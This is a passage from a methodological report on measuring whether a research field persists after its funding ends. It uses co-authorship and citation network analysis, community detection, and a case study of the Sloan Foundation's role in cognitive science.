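An analyst can remove old links from a network by using a moving window, which includes only papers from, say, the latest five years. Davies, Gush and colleagues (2020), in *Research Funding and Collaboration*, used ten-year windows to study researchers in New Zealand. They also point out that cumulative networks can make having more co-authors and having more grants appear related even if neither causes the other, because older researchers have had more time to collect both.

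Letting old links expire can change the result considerably. Citron and Way rebuilt their networks so that a link disappeared unless the pair wrote together again within two, five or ten years. For quantum computing and magnetic materials, the five- and ten-year versions looked much like the networks with permanent links. Another topic's giant component formed far more slowly, and with limits of two or five years it began to break up. The growth of giant components in earlier studies therefore depended partly on assuming that collaborations last forever.

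The most detailed case is the study of complex networks, a field that began to grow rapidly in physics around 1998. Lee, Goh and colleagues (2010), in *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution*, followed 6,816 authors who published between June 1998 and December 2008. When links were treated as permanent, the giant component (the largest group connected through co-authorship) grew to include almost half of all authors. Lee and colleagues then removed every link that a pair had not renewed within two years, a typical length for a postdoctoral contract. By the end of 2008, this rule had removed 86% of the links formed up to 2006.

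The field survived, and a smaller giant component, with between 10% and 20% of all authors, persisted from about 2001. Its members kept changing. Of the 727 people in it in December 2006, only 272 were still there two years later, when it had grown to 1,195. A field can evidently stay healthy while losing most of its links, if new ones replace them. The 86% figure probably overstates how many partnerships had ended, because a pair may need more than two years to finish a second paper.

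The choice of window also determines how soon an evaluator can see the effect of a funder leaving. Sloan's programme ended in about 2019. If its last papers took three years to appear, the first five-year window without them runs from 2023 to 2027. Until then, a moving five-year window still includes some papers from the grants, but an evaluator could already use a shorter window starting in 2023.

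### Renewal of ties after a grant

A giant component can persist even if every partnership the programme created has ended. To track those partnerships, an evaluator can list every pair of researchers who wrote together in the last years of the grants and calculate the share who write together again in a later period, after the remaining grant-funded papers have been published.

This share can usefully be split into two parts. Suppose 200 pairs wrote together near the end of a programme and 60 of them did so again later, a renewal rate of 30%. If both members were still publishing in only 120 of the pairs, then 60% of the pairs could have written together again, and 50% of those did. The 60% reflects people leaving research and the 50% reflects partnerships ending, which are different problems for a field. The first figure can be low even if no funding is lost. Kwiek and Szymula found that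 newcomers have a one-in-three chance of leaving within five years. If two newcomers write together and each independently has that chance of leaving, the chance that both are still publishing after five years is only about 44%.

Partnerships are also generally short-lived. *Quantifying the impact of weak, strong, and super ties in scientific careers* (2015) describes a collaboration network with "a remarkably high churn rate", in which a few partnerships last a lifetime and the rest fade quickly. *Interpretable Link Prediction in AI-Driven Cancer Research* (2025) finds that pairs are less likely to stop working together if they have more joint papers, especially papers with few other authors, and more likely to stop if they have longer combined careers. To judge whether a renewal rate of 30% is good or bad, the evaluator therefore needs the rate for comparison pairs who had written a similar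 number of papers together and were at similar career stages.

Only one study found for this report follows collaboration past the end of a grant. Defazio, Lockett and Wright (2009), in *Funding incentives, collaborative dynamics and scientific productivity*, tracked 294 researchers in 39 EU-funded networks over 15 years. The EU required them to collaborate as a condition of funding. After the funding ended, they collaborated less within their networks, but collaboration was then associated with higher output, which it had not been during the grants. One explanation is that the partnerships formed mainly to win money ended and the productive ones continued. If so, some drop in collaboration after a programme ends is not a cause for concern.

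Other studies that compare successful and unsuccessful grant applicants show how easily a funder can take credit for collaboration that would have happened anyway. *Interdisciplinary Research Collaborations* (2013) reports that about a quarter of the teams one programme rejected still began to publish together. Among newly active teams, the advantage of funded teams became clear only after about three years. *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, a Swiss study, found that winning made applicants more likely to write with their co-applicants, though simply entering the competition also widened their networks.

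Davies and colleagues studied the Marsden Fund, New Zealand's main open call for basic research. Two researchers who had applied together in the previous ten years were 13.8 percentage points more likely to write a paper together in a given year, and winning the grant made no clear difference. When Davies and colleagues allowed three or four years for the research to appear in print, applying together no longer had an effect, but winning made joint papers more likely. They consider the longer delays more reliable because papers that appear soon after an application often come from work already under way. However, Marsden grants last up to three years, so many of the later papers probably reported work the grants paid for. The result is good evidence that funding leads to joint papers, but it doesn't show that researchers keep writing together after the funding ends.

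### The network without the funded papers

An evaluator can check how far the network depends on a programme before the programme ends, by removing the funded papers and recalculating the giant component. This shows whether the remaining papers still connect the community. In the earlier example, the giant component falls from 100% to 50% of the eight authors, even though only one of the thirteen links is removed.

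Real networks can also depend on single papers. In the field that Lee and colleagues studied, one paper with four authors joined two large components at the end of 2003. A few months later, two papers by members of a European research project connected distant branches of the giant component and sharply reduced its average path length. Across the whole period, only 2.8% of new links joined separate components.

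Because so few links matter this much, the number of funded papers is a poor guide to how much a field relies on them. A fair benchmark is to repeatedly remove the same number of other papers, chosen at random from those with similar numbers of authors. If the giant component shrinks much more when the funded papers are removed, the programme was paying for the connections between groups. About the same shrinkage would mean that the funded papers were no more important to the network than any others.

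The result is only an estimate of what would happen without the funder. The recalculated network may look too fragmented, because some authors would have found other money for the same paper or formed other partnerships. It may also look too robust, because searches of acknowledgements miss some funded papers, and a paper with no acknowledgement can still rely on a postdoctoral researcher or a laboratory that the programme pays for.

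Links based on joint papers are better than links based on joint grants for measuring whether a field survived after its funding ended. *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research* (2015) links researchers who share a grant, and finds that the size of the giant component generally moved with total funding. In such a network, links disappear when grants end, even if the researchers keep working together.

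The analyst also needs the researchers' other papers, which don't acknowledge the funding. Ginda, Kong and Börner (2026), in *Research Collaborations Within and Across Disciplines in NIH-Funded Atlas Programs*, studied 1,255 publications from three programmes that map human cells and tissues. They built one network from all the publications and another from only those that joined two or more funded projects, which were rare but involved many of the projects. However, all 1,255 publications acknowledge the programmes' awards, so removing the funded papers would leave no network to examine.

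They found that principal investigators, who lead the projects, were more strongly associated with papers that joined different parts of a programme than with papers from a single project. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest instead that postdoctoral researchers connect researchers in a field by moving between institutions every few years, though they did not test this. The funding gaps that Tham and colleagues studied pushed out students and postdoctoral researchers but not faculty, so a network that depends on project leaders might survive a cut that would break up one that depends on postdoctoral researchers.

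Much of the necessary material already exists for the Sloan community. The data include 16,834 papers with at least one author from the funded community, and Sloan funded 286 of them (1.7%). Hicks and colleagues marked the funded papers and released the list and their code. An analyst could remove the 286 papers from the original network, then add everything the same authors and their newer colleagues have published since 2018.

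## Whether papers in the field keep citing one another

Researchers who no longer write papers together may still use one another's results. Citations partly record that use, including between people who have never met. After the funding ends, an analyst can check whether the field's new papers still cite one another more often than expected by chance. The list of papers for this test should come from a text search or a fixed set of authors, not from citation links.

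### Old links and new ones

The three kinds of citation link (direct citation, co-citation and shared references, or bibliographic coupling) differ in how much they reveal about recent work.

*Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) points out that the co-citation link between two papers can strengthen for as long as new papers cite both. The references that two papers share, by contrast, are fixed once both are published. Co-citation also leaves out papers that nobody has cited yet, so it is a poor guide to the most recent years.

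Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, used papers with at least 100 references, many of them reviews of a topic, to test the three kinds of link. A good set of clusters should put most of such a paper's references into a few clusters, and direct citation did this best. Direct citation is therefore well suited to mapping a topic over its whole history, but an evaluator of survival needs to know about current work. Klavans and Boyack cite the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who in 1965 distinguished the "research front", roughly the 50 newest papers on a topic, from the accumulated literature behind it. Shared references between new papers show what is happening at the front, while a network of every direct citation ever made mostly shows the accumulated literature.

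### How an algorithm finds communities

An obvious way to divide a citation network is to look for groups with few citations between them. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why this fails: putting every paper into one group leaves no citations between groups at all. The useful comparison is with chance. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share that would fall inside them if the links were random but every paper kept its number of links. In the form used in *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013), it is

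*Q* = the sum, over all communities, of [*l*/*M* − (*d*/2*M*)^2^]

*M* is the number of links in the whole network. For each community, *l* is the number of links between its papers, and *d* is the sum of its papers' link counts, which counts each of those links twice.

The eight-author network from the previous section can serve as an example if the points are papers. Two groups of four papers are fully linked within themselves, and one further link joins the groups. Here *M* is 13, and each group has an *l* of 6 and a *d* of 13. Treating the groups as separate communities gives

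*Q* = 2 × [6/13 − (13/26)^2^] = 0.42

Putting all eight papers in one community gives 0, and splitting them into two communities that each contain two papers from each group gives a negative value. The algorithm would therefore choose the two original groups.

Citations also have a direction, and *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives a version of modularity that accounts for it. In this version, the expected number of citations from one paper to another is the number of references in the first, times the number of citations to the second, divided by the total number of citations in the network.

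Real networks have too many possible divisions to test each one. The widely used Louvain method starts with every paper in its own community and moves papers into neighbouring communities whenever that raises modularity. It then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process.

Maximizing modularity can merge small communities just because the rest of the network has grown. Suppose the same eight papers belong to a network with 100 links and still have no links to the other papers. As two communities they now add 0.112 to the modularity, and as one they add 0.113, so the algorithm merges them. It does this once the network has 85 links, although nothing about the eight papers has changed. In a growing database, a field that stays the same size could therefore seem to have been absorbed by its neighbour. Before reporting a merger, an evaluator should check that citations between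 the two groups actually increased.

Many divisions can also have almost the same modularity, so two runs of a program may produce different communities. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, run the program many times and record how often each pair of papers lands in the same community. They then group the papers by those frequencies and repeat until every run produces the same communities. On artificial networks with known communities, this method was more accurate than single runs.

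### Following a community over time

To decide whether a community found in one year is the same as one found the next, analysts compare their members:

overlap = members in both communities ÷ members in either

If a community of 100 papers is followed by one of 120, and 80 papers are in both, the overlap is 80 out of 140 distinct papers, or 0.57. The analyst treats them as the same community if the overlap is above a chosen threshold.

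In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) applied this to 20,604 papers connected with explainable AI, research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. They used the following rules.

| Event | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| Birth | A community matches no earlier one |
| Continuation | A community matches one earlier community |
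| Split | Two or more communities match the same earlier one |
| Merger | One community matches two or more earlier ones |
| Death | A community matches nothing in any later year |

The choice of threshold can decide whether a field appears to have survived. If a community grows from 100 papers to 250 and keeps all of the original 100, the overlap is only 0.40, so an analyst using a threshold of 0.5 would record the death of one field and the birth of another. An even split causes a similar problem, because neither half can overlap the original by more than 0.5. *Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks* (2017), a survey of these methods, notes that analysts often define splits and mergers with ad hoc thresholds, so an evaluator should try several. Recent deaths should also be treated as provisional, since a community can disappear for a few years and then return.

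When a group's members are people, low overlap between its earlier and later members may be a good sign. In *Quantifying social group evolution*, Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007) followed groups of co-authors among more than 30,000 physicists. Large groups lasted longest when their members kept changing, and small groups when their members stayed the same.

### Neuroscience becomes a separate community

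Rosvall and Bergstrom give the clearest example of a field separating from its parent disciplines in *Mapping change in large networks* (2008). They grouped about 7,000 journals by the citations between them, using some 35 million citations from 1997 to 2007. They counted only citations to articles from the previous two years and excluded each journal's citations to itself.

To separate real changes from noise, they made about 1,000 copies of each year's network, randomly varied the number of citations between journals in each copy, and regrouped the journals. They counted a set of journals as firmly part of a field if the set stayed together in at least 95% of the copies.

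In 2001, the journals that would later form neuroscience were spread over three fields: 102 in molecular and cell biology (84 of them firmly grouped there), 80 in neurology and 36 in psychology. By 2003, many of the 102 were still grouped with molecular and cell biology, but only 5 of them firmly. In 2005, they joined the neurology journals and some of the psychology journals in a separate field, the fifth largest in science.

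The ties to the old discipline had therefore weakened two years before the new field appeared. A field being absorbed might show the reverse, with its journals still grouped together but less and less firmly. This is only an inference from one field's growth, and the study did not examine funding.

### The share of references that stay inside the field

The inward citation share is a simpler measure that needs no algorithm. It is the fraction of all references in the field's papers that cite other papers in the field.

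The share of a field's references that go to its own papers depends on the size of the field. If a field accounts for 2% of all papers, about 2% of its references would go to those papers even if its authors cited at random. The table gives an invented example.

| | Field's share of all papers | Inward citation share | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the programme | 2% | 20% | 10 times |
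| Later, if the field has grown | 4% | 30% | 7.5 times |
| Later, if the field has shrunk | 1% | 15% | 15 times |

In the field that shrank, the inward share fell because there were fewer papers to cite, even though its authors favored one another's work more strongly than before. The field's size should come from the same database, and from the same publication years as the papers its authors could have cited.

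Cunningham and Greene instead correct for size by dividing the citations between two communities by the number of possible pairs of papers. This makes growing fields look weaker. If every paper cites ten others in its field, the result is 1% in a field of 1,000 papers and 0.5% in a field of 2,000, although no author has changed how they cite.

Data in *Nanotechnology as a Field of Science* (Leydesdorff and Zhou, 2006) show how much an inward share can depend on one journal's citations to itself. In 2004, *Nano Letters* contained 12,131 references, of which 872 (7.2%) went to the six journals with "nano" in their titles. Of those 872, 727 went to *Nano Letters* itself and 145 (1.2% of all its references) went to the other five. Unless those five journals were unusually large, 1.2% is still well above chance, because they made up less than 0.1% of the thousands of journals in the index.

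### A core set of nanotechnology journals

Leydesdorff and Zhou tested whether citations could separate nanotechnology from the disciplines around it. They started with the same six journals and added those with strong citation links to them, for a total of 67. When they used a statistical method to group journals with similar citation patterns, they found no distinct nanotechnology group, because the six were too closely linked to chemistry and physics.

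Leydesdorff and Zhou had more success with betweenness centrality, which measures how often a journal lies on the shortest path between two others. They used it to identify a core of ten journals, including *Nano Letters*, *Nanotechnology* and *Advanced Materials*, among the 38 that the original six cited most. The wider set had contained 85 journals a year earlier, and they took the drop to 38 as a sign that the field was becoming more focused.

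The next year's data reversed that trend. Leydesdorff (2008), in *The delineation of nanoscience and nanotechnology in terms of journals and patents*, repeated the method for 2005 and found 142 journals in the wider set. He attributes the increase to one new starting journal, which brought in much of the life sciences. The core grew to twelve journals and kept eight of the original ten. The size of the wider set is therefore weak evidence of the field's growth or decline. The core is steadier, but high betweenness identifies journals that connect disciplines, and those journals do not necessarily cite mainly one another.

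### How quickly fields decline

Most studies of declining fields do not examine the loss of a funder, but they suggest how long an evaluator may have to wait to see a decline. Lancichinetti and Fortunato followed communities in the citation network of the American Physical Society's journals and found that a topic took, on average, about ten years to peak and about ten more to decline. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) finds instead that new topics spread within a few years and fade over decades. The exceptions were topics that became useful in industry or in other research, such as lasers. These grew at least as fast as physics as a whole.

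The pace of decline depends partly on what is counted. A citation community can shrink because its papers have joined another community, even if the research continues. With either pattern, though, an evaluator who looks three years after the funding ends may see little decline in a field that is fading.

### A group that cites only itself

A small group whose members cite only one another has a very high inward share and forms an obvious community, but it may have little future because few outsiders have found its results useful enough to build on.

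Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, tested whether this kind of isolation predicts collapse in 28,504 biomedical subfields. They measured each subfield's social diffusion by how far the authors citing it were from its own authors in the collaboration network. They found 4,480 collapses, defined as extreme two-year drops in citations with no recovery. Subfields with low social diffusion (one standard deviation below average) had 74% higher odds of collapse than those with high diffusion (one above), after adjustment for age, size, growth and earlier citations.

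An early paper from Piero Anversa's group on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells quickly gathered citations, mostly from closely connected researchers. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 related papers. An early paper on cancer immunotherapy gained citations more slowly but from a much wider range of researchers, and that field went on to produce major treatments.

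The result is good evidence that isolation is a warning sign, at least in biomedicine. It may apply less well to ordinary fields, because Kang and colleagues defined every subfield around a paper by an eminent scientist. They also point out that a new and risky line of research may need a small, close group at first. Isolation is therefore more worrying after ten years of funding than after two.

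A field can keep receiving grants for some time after other researchers have lost interest, which can hide its collapse. Papers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse.

Among the co-authorship groups that Palla and colleagues studied, those with a moderate share of links to outsiders lasted longer than those with a very low or very high share.

An incomplete list of papers can also make a group look isolated. Cunningham and Greene found that research on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images was one of the most isolated communities in their data. They connect this with a separate review that found serious flaws in such methods and none fit for clinical use. But their list contained only papers with citation links to explainable AI, so it would have missed many of the community's links to medicine.

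### A field that everyone has adopted

Success can also make a citation community disappear. In Cunningham and Greene's data, a community of statistics papers on regression models dissolved after 2010 because papers on many other topics had begun to cite them, and these outside links came to outweigh the links between the regression papers. This did not mean that regression had died. A community of research on neural networks split before 2005. One part, on extracting rules from networks, continued, and the rest dissolved into applications and subfields.

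These "deaths" follow from how Cunningham and Greene built the network, which is cumulative and so never loses a paper or a citation. A group of papers can remain a community indefinitely after researchers abandon it, and may dissolve when other fields adopt it. Of the 435 communities they followed, 163 had dissolved before 2023, but we can't tell from that count alone how many had failed.

An evaluator can distinguish adoption from failure by checking whether new papers still address the field's questions. *The evolution of scientific literature as metastable knowledge states* (2022) applies similar rules for births, splits, mergers and deaths to groups of papers with similar text. If the text group continues after the citation community dissolves, the research probably continues inside other disciplines that have absorbed it. If both disappear but other fields still cite the old papers,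 the research has stopped but its results are still in use.

### Old papers that people still cite

Researchers can go on citing a field's classic papers long after new work has stopped. In the preprints that Singh and colleagues studied, the average number of references to earlier papers in the same field rose steadily from the field's beginning to its late decline. The researchers suggest that the community was consolidating around its own work, but part of the rise may have occurred because an older field has more papers to cite.

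Building a new network for each year does not fully solve this. *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) builds each year's network from pairs of papers that were cited together that year, but the papers themselves may be decades old. Rosvall and Bergstrom's rule works better because it counts only citations to papers from the previous two years, so the count falls to zero once a field stops producing papers that others cite. Some disciplines take longer to cite new work, so an evaluator may need a longer window and should use the same one for the comparison topics.

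### Recent papers and new authors

Another useful measure is how many times newcomers cite the field's recent papers. A newcomer here is someone who first published in the field within the past five years and has never written with any of the cited paper's authors. The second condition matters because a new doctoral student citing their supervisor is weak evidence that the work attracts anyone else. The evaluator should also count citations from outside the field to its recent papers.

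| | New papers on the field's questions | Inward share, compared with chance | Newcomers citing recent papers | Outsiders citing recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining field | Many | High | Many | Some or many |
| Isolated group | Some or many | Very high | Few | Few |
| Absorbed field | Many, mostly in other disciplines | Falling | Few | Many |
| Old papers still cited | Few | Can stay high | Few | Few |

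Real fields will fall between these rows, and the evaluator can judge what counts as "few" only by comparison with topics of similar size and age. In a very small field, almost everyone may have written with everyone else, so the evaluator could exclude only co-authors from the past five years.

While a programme is running, it pays many of the newcomers, so the evaluator should repeat the count, leaving out citing papers that acknowledge the funder, as with the co-authorship network. If few newcomers remain, the field's apparent renewal depends on the programme.

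Citations also take longer than co-authorship to reflect a loss of funding. Suppose the last grant ends in 2020 and its final papers appear in 2023. A measure that counts citations to papers from the previous two years will include some of those papers until 2025, and one that uses five years will include them until 2028. An evaluator who needs an answer sooner can exclude papers funded by the program, both as citing and as cited papers, and check whether newcomers cite recent work that other funders paid for.

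## Journals, conferences, degree programmes and research centres

A field whose members cite one another also needs places to publish and meet, a way to train newcomers, and employers. Journals, conferences, degree programmes and research centres meet these needs. They are easy to count, but the counts change slowly, because a journal can keep its title and a university can keep offering its degree long after the funding that helped start them has ended.

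| Institution | What it does for the field | Early sign of lost money | What may hide the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Reviews and publishes papers | Fewer submissions and new authors | The journal still publishes as many articles |
| Conference | Brings researchers and recruits together | Fewer students and travel grants | The event keeps its name and its regulars |
| Degree programme | Trains successors | Fewer new students | Earlier intakes are still graduating |
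| Permanent posts | Pay salaries for decades | Fewer appointments | Existing professors stay until they retire |
| Research centre | Pays temporary staff and shares equipment | Staff contracts end | The name, website and director remain |

When funding ends, conferences are usually affected first, because organisers have to find money for each meeting. Journal submissions fall later, once researchers have written up the work the last grants paid for. Losses of degree programmes and permanent posts can take many years to appear.

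### What to count

A fall in submissions to a journal may not be visible from outside, because the editors can publish the same number of papers by accepting a larger share. A journal that receives 300 submissions a year and publishes 90 accepts 30% of them. If submissions fall to 200, it can still publish 90 by accepting 45%. An evaluator should therefore ask the editors for submission figures, including the number from people who have never published in the journal before.

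Some journals release their submission figures. Submissions to *Cognitive Science*, the main journal of a field that combines psychology, linguistics, computer science and other disciplines to study the mind, rose from about 280 in 2014 to well over 400 in 2020, according to the Cognitive Science Society's *Welcome address from the incoming Executive Editor of the Cognitive Science Journal*. That is an increase of more than 40%, compared with the 27% expected if scientific literature grew at its long-run rate of 4.1% a year. The journal had also become much faster at publishing accepted papers, which may have attracted authors from elsewhere, so the field may have grown less than the journal's submissions.

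When a field declines, the number of graduates falls even later than the number of articles. A doctoral programme that admits ten students a year, each of whom takes five years, will go on producing ten graduates a year for five years after it stops admitting anyone. The number of new students falls immediately. Who pays for them also matters, because a programme may fill its places only while a foundation funds the stipends.

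Permanent posts change slowest. In a department of 20 professors with 30-year careers and an even spread of ages, about two retire every three years. If the university stops replacing them, about 17 are still there five years later. The evaluator should therefore count new appointments, and check whether the university pays the salaries from its own budget, because a chair that depends on a renewable grant is not permanent for this purpose.

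### The Sloan Foundation and cognitive science

Cognitive science is a useful test of these institutions because its early funder, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, stopped funding the field about four decades ago, long enough for even professors to be replaced. The foundation later paid for the research on microbes in buildings.

*The cognitive revolution* (Miller, 2003) is a participant's account of the field's origins. By 1960, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists at several universities were working on related problems under different names. In 1976 Sloan, which had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience, wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind. Two of its vice-presidents chose the name "cognitive science" for the next programme. When Miller heard that Sloan might put the money into artificial intelligence (AI), he argued that it would all be spent on computers.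 He persuaded the foundation to include six disciplines: psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy.

A committee met once, in 1978, to describe the state of the field. Its members knew little about disciplines other than their own, so each summarised their own and the editors patched the summaries together. The report included a hexagon with a discipline at each corner and lines for 11 of the 15 possible links between them.

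Sloan then made grants to several universities on condition that they use them to promote communication between disciplines. Seminars and symposia flourished for several years. The foundation did not follow up the programme, and Miller gives no total for its spending, so his account cannot show how much of the field's activity depended on Sloan.

The field's journal and society had other origins. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) reports that a few researchers from AI and psychology founded the journal in 1977 and incorporated the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. Both still exist. Teaching seems to have needed more outside funding. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, the report of a 1993 workshop for the US National Science Foundation, concluded that new courses would require another round of money from government and private foundations. This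 suggests that universities were not yet paying for all the teaching the field's researchers wanted, although people who want to develop courses have a reason to ask for money.

### Who writes and cites the field's papers

In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) examined whether the field had moved from being multidisciplinary, with several disciplines contributing side by side, to being interdisciplinary, with shared theories and methods. They used four indicators: authors' affiliations, citation patterns, the doctoral training of professors, and undergraduate curricula. They concluded that the field had not become interdisciplinary. In their view, psychology has largely absorbed its research, and cognitive science teaching has no agreed content.

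One analysis of affiliations covered the 1,020 articles that *Cognitive Science* had published since 2000. According to *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020), most contributors were researchers in psychology programmes, and fewer than 10% of affiliations were with departments or programmes in cognitive science. The figure is low partly because few such departments exist, so people who consider themselves cognitive scientists usually have to work in other departments.

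Other studies have measured psychology's share in different ways.

| Period | What was counted | Psychology's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Authors in the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* that year | About 25% |
| 2008 | The same | Just over 50% |
| 2002–2006 | Submissions to *Cognitive Science* whose authors listed psychology as a field | 78.0% |
| 2015–2019 | The same | 70.7% |
| 2012–2022 | First authors in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* | 57% |
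| 2012–2022 | First authors in the society's conference proceedings | 50% |
| 2012–2022 | First authors in *Psychological Science*, a psychology journal | 59% |

The figures for 1978 and 2008 come from Gentner, who in 2010 extended the trend and predicted that psychologists would write the whole journal by 2038. The submission figures, from Rick Cooper, then the journal's editor, suggest that the rise has stopped. These figures are higher than the others because authors could list more than one field. Although the field began with the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, the share of submissions listing AI or computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6% over the same period.

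The figures for 2012–2022 come from *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024). It sorted authors by department for 9,386 articles and reviews from two cognitive science journals and the conference proceedings, and for 3,410 from two psychology journals. It put any department with "cognitive" or "brain" in its name in a separate mixed category, so it probably undercounted psychologists.

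By this method, even *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, drew only 59% of its first authors from psychology departments, so 57% is about as high as one would expect if *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* were psychology journals too. Eight of the ten most common keywords in the two cognitive science journals were also among the top ten in the psychology journals. The exceptions were language acquisition and computational modelling, which was the second most common keyword in the conference proceedings. The field therefore seems to have kept a distinctive method while sharing most of its topics and people with psychology.

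None of this shows that the end of Sloan's programme caused psychology's rise. The analysis by Núñez and colleagues starts in 2000, long after the grants, and does not compare universities that received Sloan money with similar ones that did not. Gentner's proportions rose steadily from 1978, when the programme was only beginning.

Because total submissions grew by about 40%, a discipline's share could halve while its submissions fell by only 30%. An evaluator who wants to know whether linguists or philosophers are leaving should report counts as well as percentages.

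Núñez and colleagues analysed the journals that *Cognitive Science* cited, and the journals that cited it, in 2000, 2007 and 2014. They found many psychology journals, few in neuroscience, and none in anthropology or philosophy. Hierarchical clustering, which groups the most similar journals first and then joins those groups into larger ones, placed *Cognitive Science* among the psychology journals.

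Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objects that a tree is a poor way to represent a field like this. It has to place a journal that connects several disciplines on one branch, and if psychologists write most of the journal's papers and cite what they know, that branch will be psychology. In his reading of the results, the core cognitive science journals grouped together more strongly between 2000 and 2014 and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. If he is right, the field was becoming more distinct as a citation community even though psychologists dominated it. Both findings can be true because the departments researchers work in don't determine which research they cite.

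Counting journal citations misses some disciplines almost entirely. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of an article by Astuti and Harris in *Cognitive Science*. More than half of its 51 references were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals, because anthropologists often publish in books. Many more such articles would hardly change a count of journal citations. Bender adds that psychology has between ten and a hundred times as many potential contributors as anthropology, so nobody should expect the two to contribute equally.

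She also looked at the society's newer journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*. Of 442 contributions to its themed collections from 2009 to 2018, 55 (12%) dealt with anthropology or culture, or used anthropological methods. Its editors actively seek work from outside the mainstream, partly to make up for the narrowness of ordinary submissions. They can find such work when they look for it, but submissions to *Cognitive Science* are a better guide to what arrives without that effort.

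### Who trains the next generation

A field that recruits successors should eventually fill some of its posts with its own graduates. In mature disciplines such as mathematics, professors normally hold doctorates in the subject they teach. Núñez and colleagues found only four cognitive science departments that awarded doctorates, and most of their professors had trained in one of the older disciplines. Psychology was overrepresented, and the mix of disciplines varied greatly between departments. Bender notes that none of the professors had a background in anthropology.

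The share of a department's teachers who hold doctorates in the field is a better test of self-sufficiency than authors' affiliations, but it reflects past hiring. A professor appointed in 1985 could hardly have earned a doctorate in cognitive science, because almost no university offered one. To see whether the field now supplies its own teachers, an evaluator should count only people appointed recently, for example in the past ten years. The evaluator should also track the departments' graduates, since some may teach the subject in psychology or linguistics departments.

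Núñez and colleagues examined all 33 North American institutions that offered a bachelor's degree in cognitive science in 2018. They counted how many of the required courses were explicitly about cognitive science.

| Share of required courses explicitly about cognitive science | Institutions |
|---|---|
| None | 7 (21%) |
| Some, up to 25% | 11 (33%) |
| More than 25%, up to 50% | 7 (21%) |
| More than 50% | 8 (24%) |

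No subject, not even psychology, was in the core requirements of more than 80% of the institutions, and anthropology was in none.

Lombrozo (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Cognitive Science in Higher Education*, points out that few universities have a cognitive science department, and that even those often rely on other departments' courses. Goldrick (2025), in *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*, describes a programme without a department, in which students take 14 courses. Two of the required courses are specifically for cognitive science students, who can choose about two more. The programme has the equivalent of half a teaching post of its own.

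A degree programme that relies mostly on other departments' courses is cheap to run, so a university has little reason to close it when a grant ends. But those departments could stop offering the courses, and if one person left, there might be nobody whose job is to connect them. The number of degrees does not reveal this fragility, so an evaluator should also find out how many posts belong to the programme and who would replace the person in charge.

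### The limits of degree codes

Official statistics seem to be an easier way to follow a field's teaching. Colleges in the United States report to the federal government the degrees they award, using codes from a standard list, the Classification of Instructional Programs. An analyst can add up the degrees under a field's code for each year.

The code classifies the programme without recording what its students learned. The seven institutions that required no course explicitly about cognitive science could report their graduates under the same code as the eight where such courses made up most of the requirements. The statistics can also miss people who studied the field. A search for degree titles containing "cognitive science" would leave out Stanford University's related degree, Symbolic Systems, and a student who specialises in cognitive science within a psychology degree will probably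 be counted only as a psychology graduate.

Codes also change more slowly than fields do. Until the government creates a code for a new subject, colleges have to use a broader or neighbouring one. When the new code arrives, some relabel existing programmes to use it. A university may also keep teaching the same courses but move them into a larger degree, so that graduates are no longer counted under the field.

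The evaluator can separate these changes from real ones by comparing course lists and enrolment at a sample of universities before and after the funding ended.

### Whether a field needs a common curriculum

*Topics in Cognitive Science* published 11 commentaries on the study. Few critics disputed psychology's dominance, so most of the argument was about whether Núñez and colleagues had chosen the right standard.

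McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, reject the criteria altogether. They argue that the criteria do not reflect the field's true nature, and that it is thriving in both research and education. The growth in submissions supports their claim about research, but even critics of the study disagree about education. Bender also thinks the study is too pessimistic, but she accepts its findings on curricula and doctoral training, and considers them bad news because a field's future depends so much on training.

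Gentner argues that cognitive science never aimed at a single theory. She asked two of the society's founders about this. Don Norman replied that he had never expected one coherent view of cognition, and that no discipline has one. Allan Collins said the founders had simply thought that researchers in AI, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues and should have a journal. Both men were recalling events from 40 years earlier, and not every founder remembered them that way. Miller wrote in 2003 of "the original dream of a unified science", though he preferred the plural term "cognitive sciences".

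The terms of a funder's grants are a more reliable standard for judging its programme than people's memories. Sloan required universities to promote communication between disciplines, but not to merge those disciplines or agree on a curriculum. By that standard the programme worked for at least several years, and Miller believes its influence lasted. The decline in submissions from computer scientists suggests that some of the communication has since weakened, at least in the main journal.

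Schunn argues that physics and chemistry have settled introductory courses because much of the content is more than a century old. He adds that psychology might fail the curriculum test too, because psychologists still disagree about the main cause of forgetting, which they have studied since the 1880s. He also argues that cognitive science departments with different strengths are less likely to fail together. If they all relied heavily on neuroscience, a fall in neuroscience funding would damage all of them at once.

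The argument that variety in curricula protects a field matters most when the field has lost a funder. But variety protects the field only if the departments also have different sources of money. Ten departments with different curricula are all at risk if the same foundation pays for their students.

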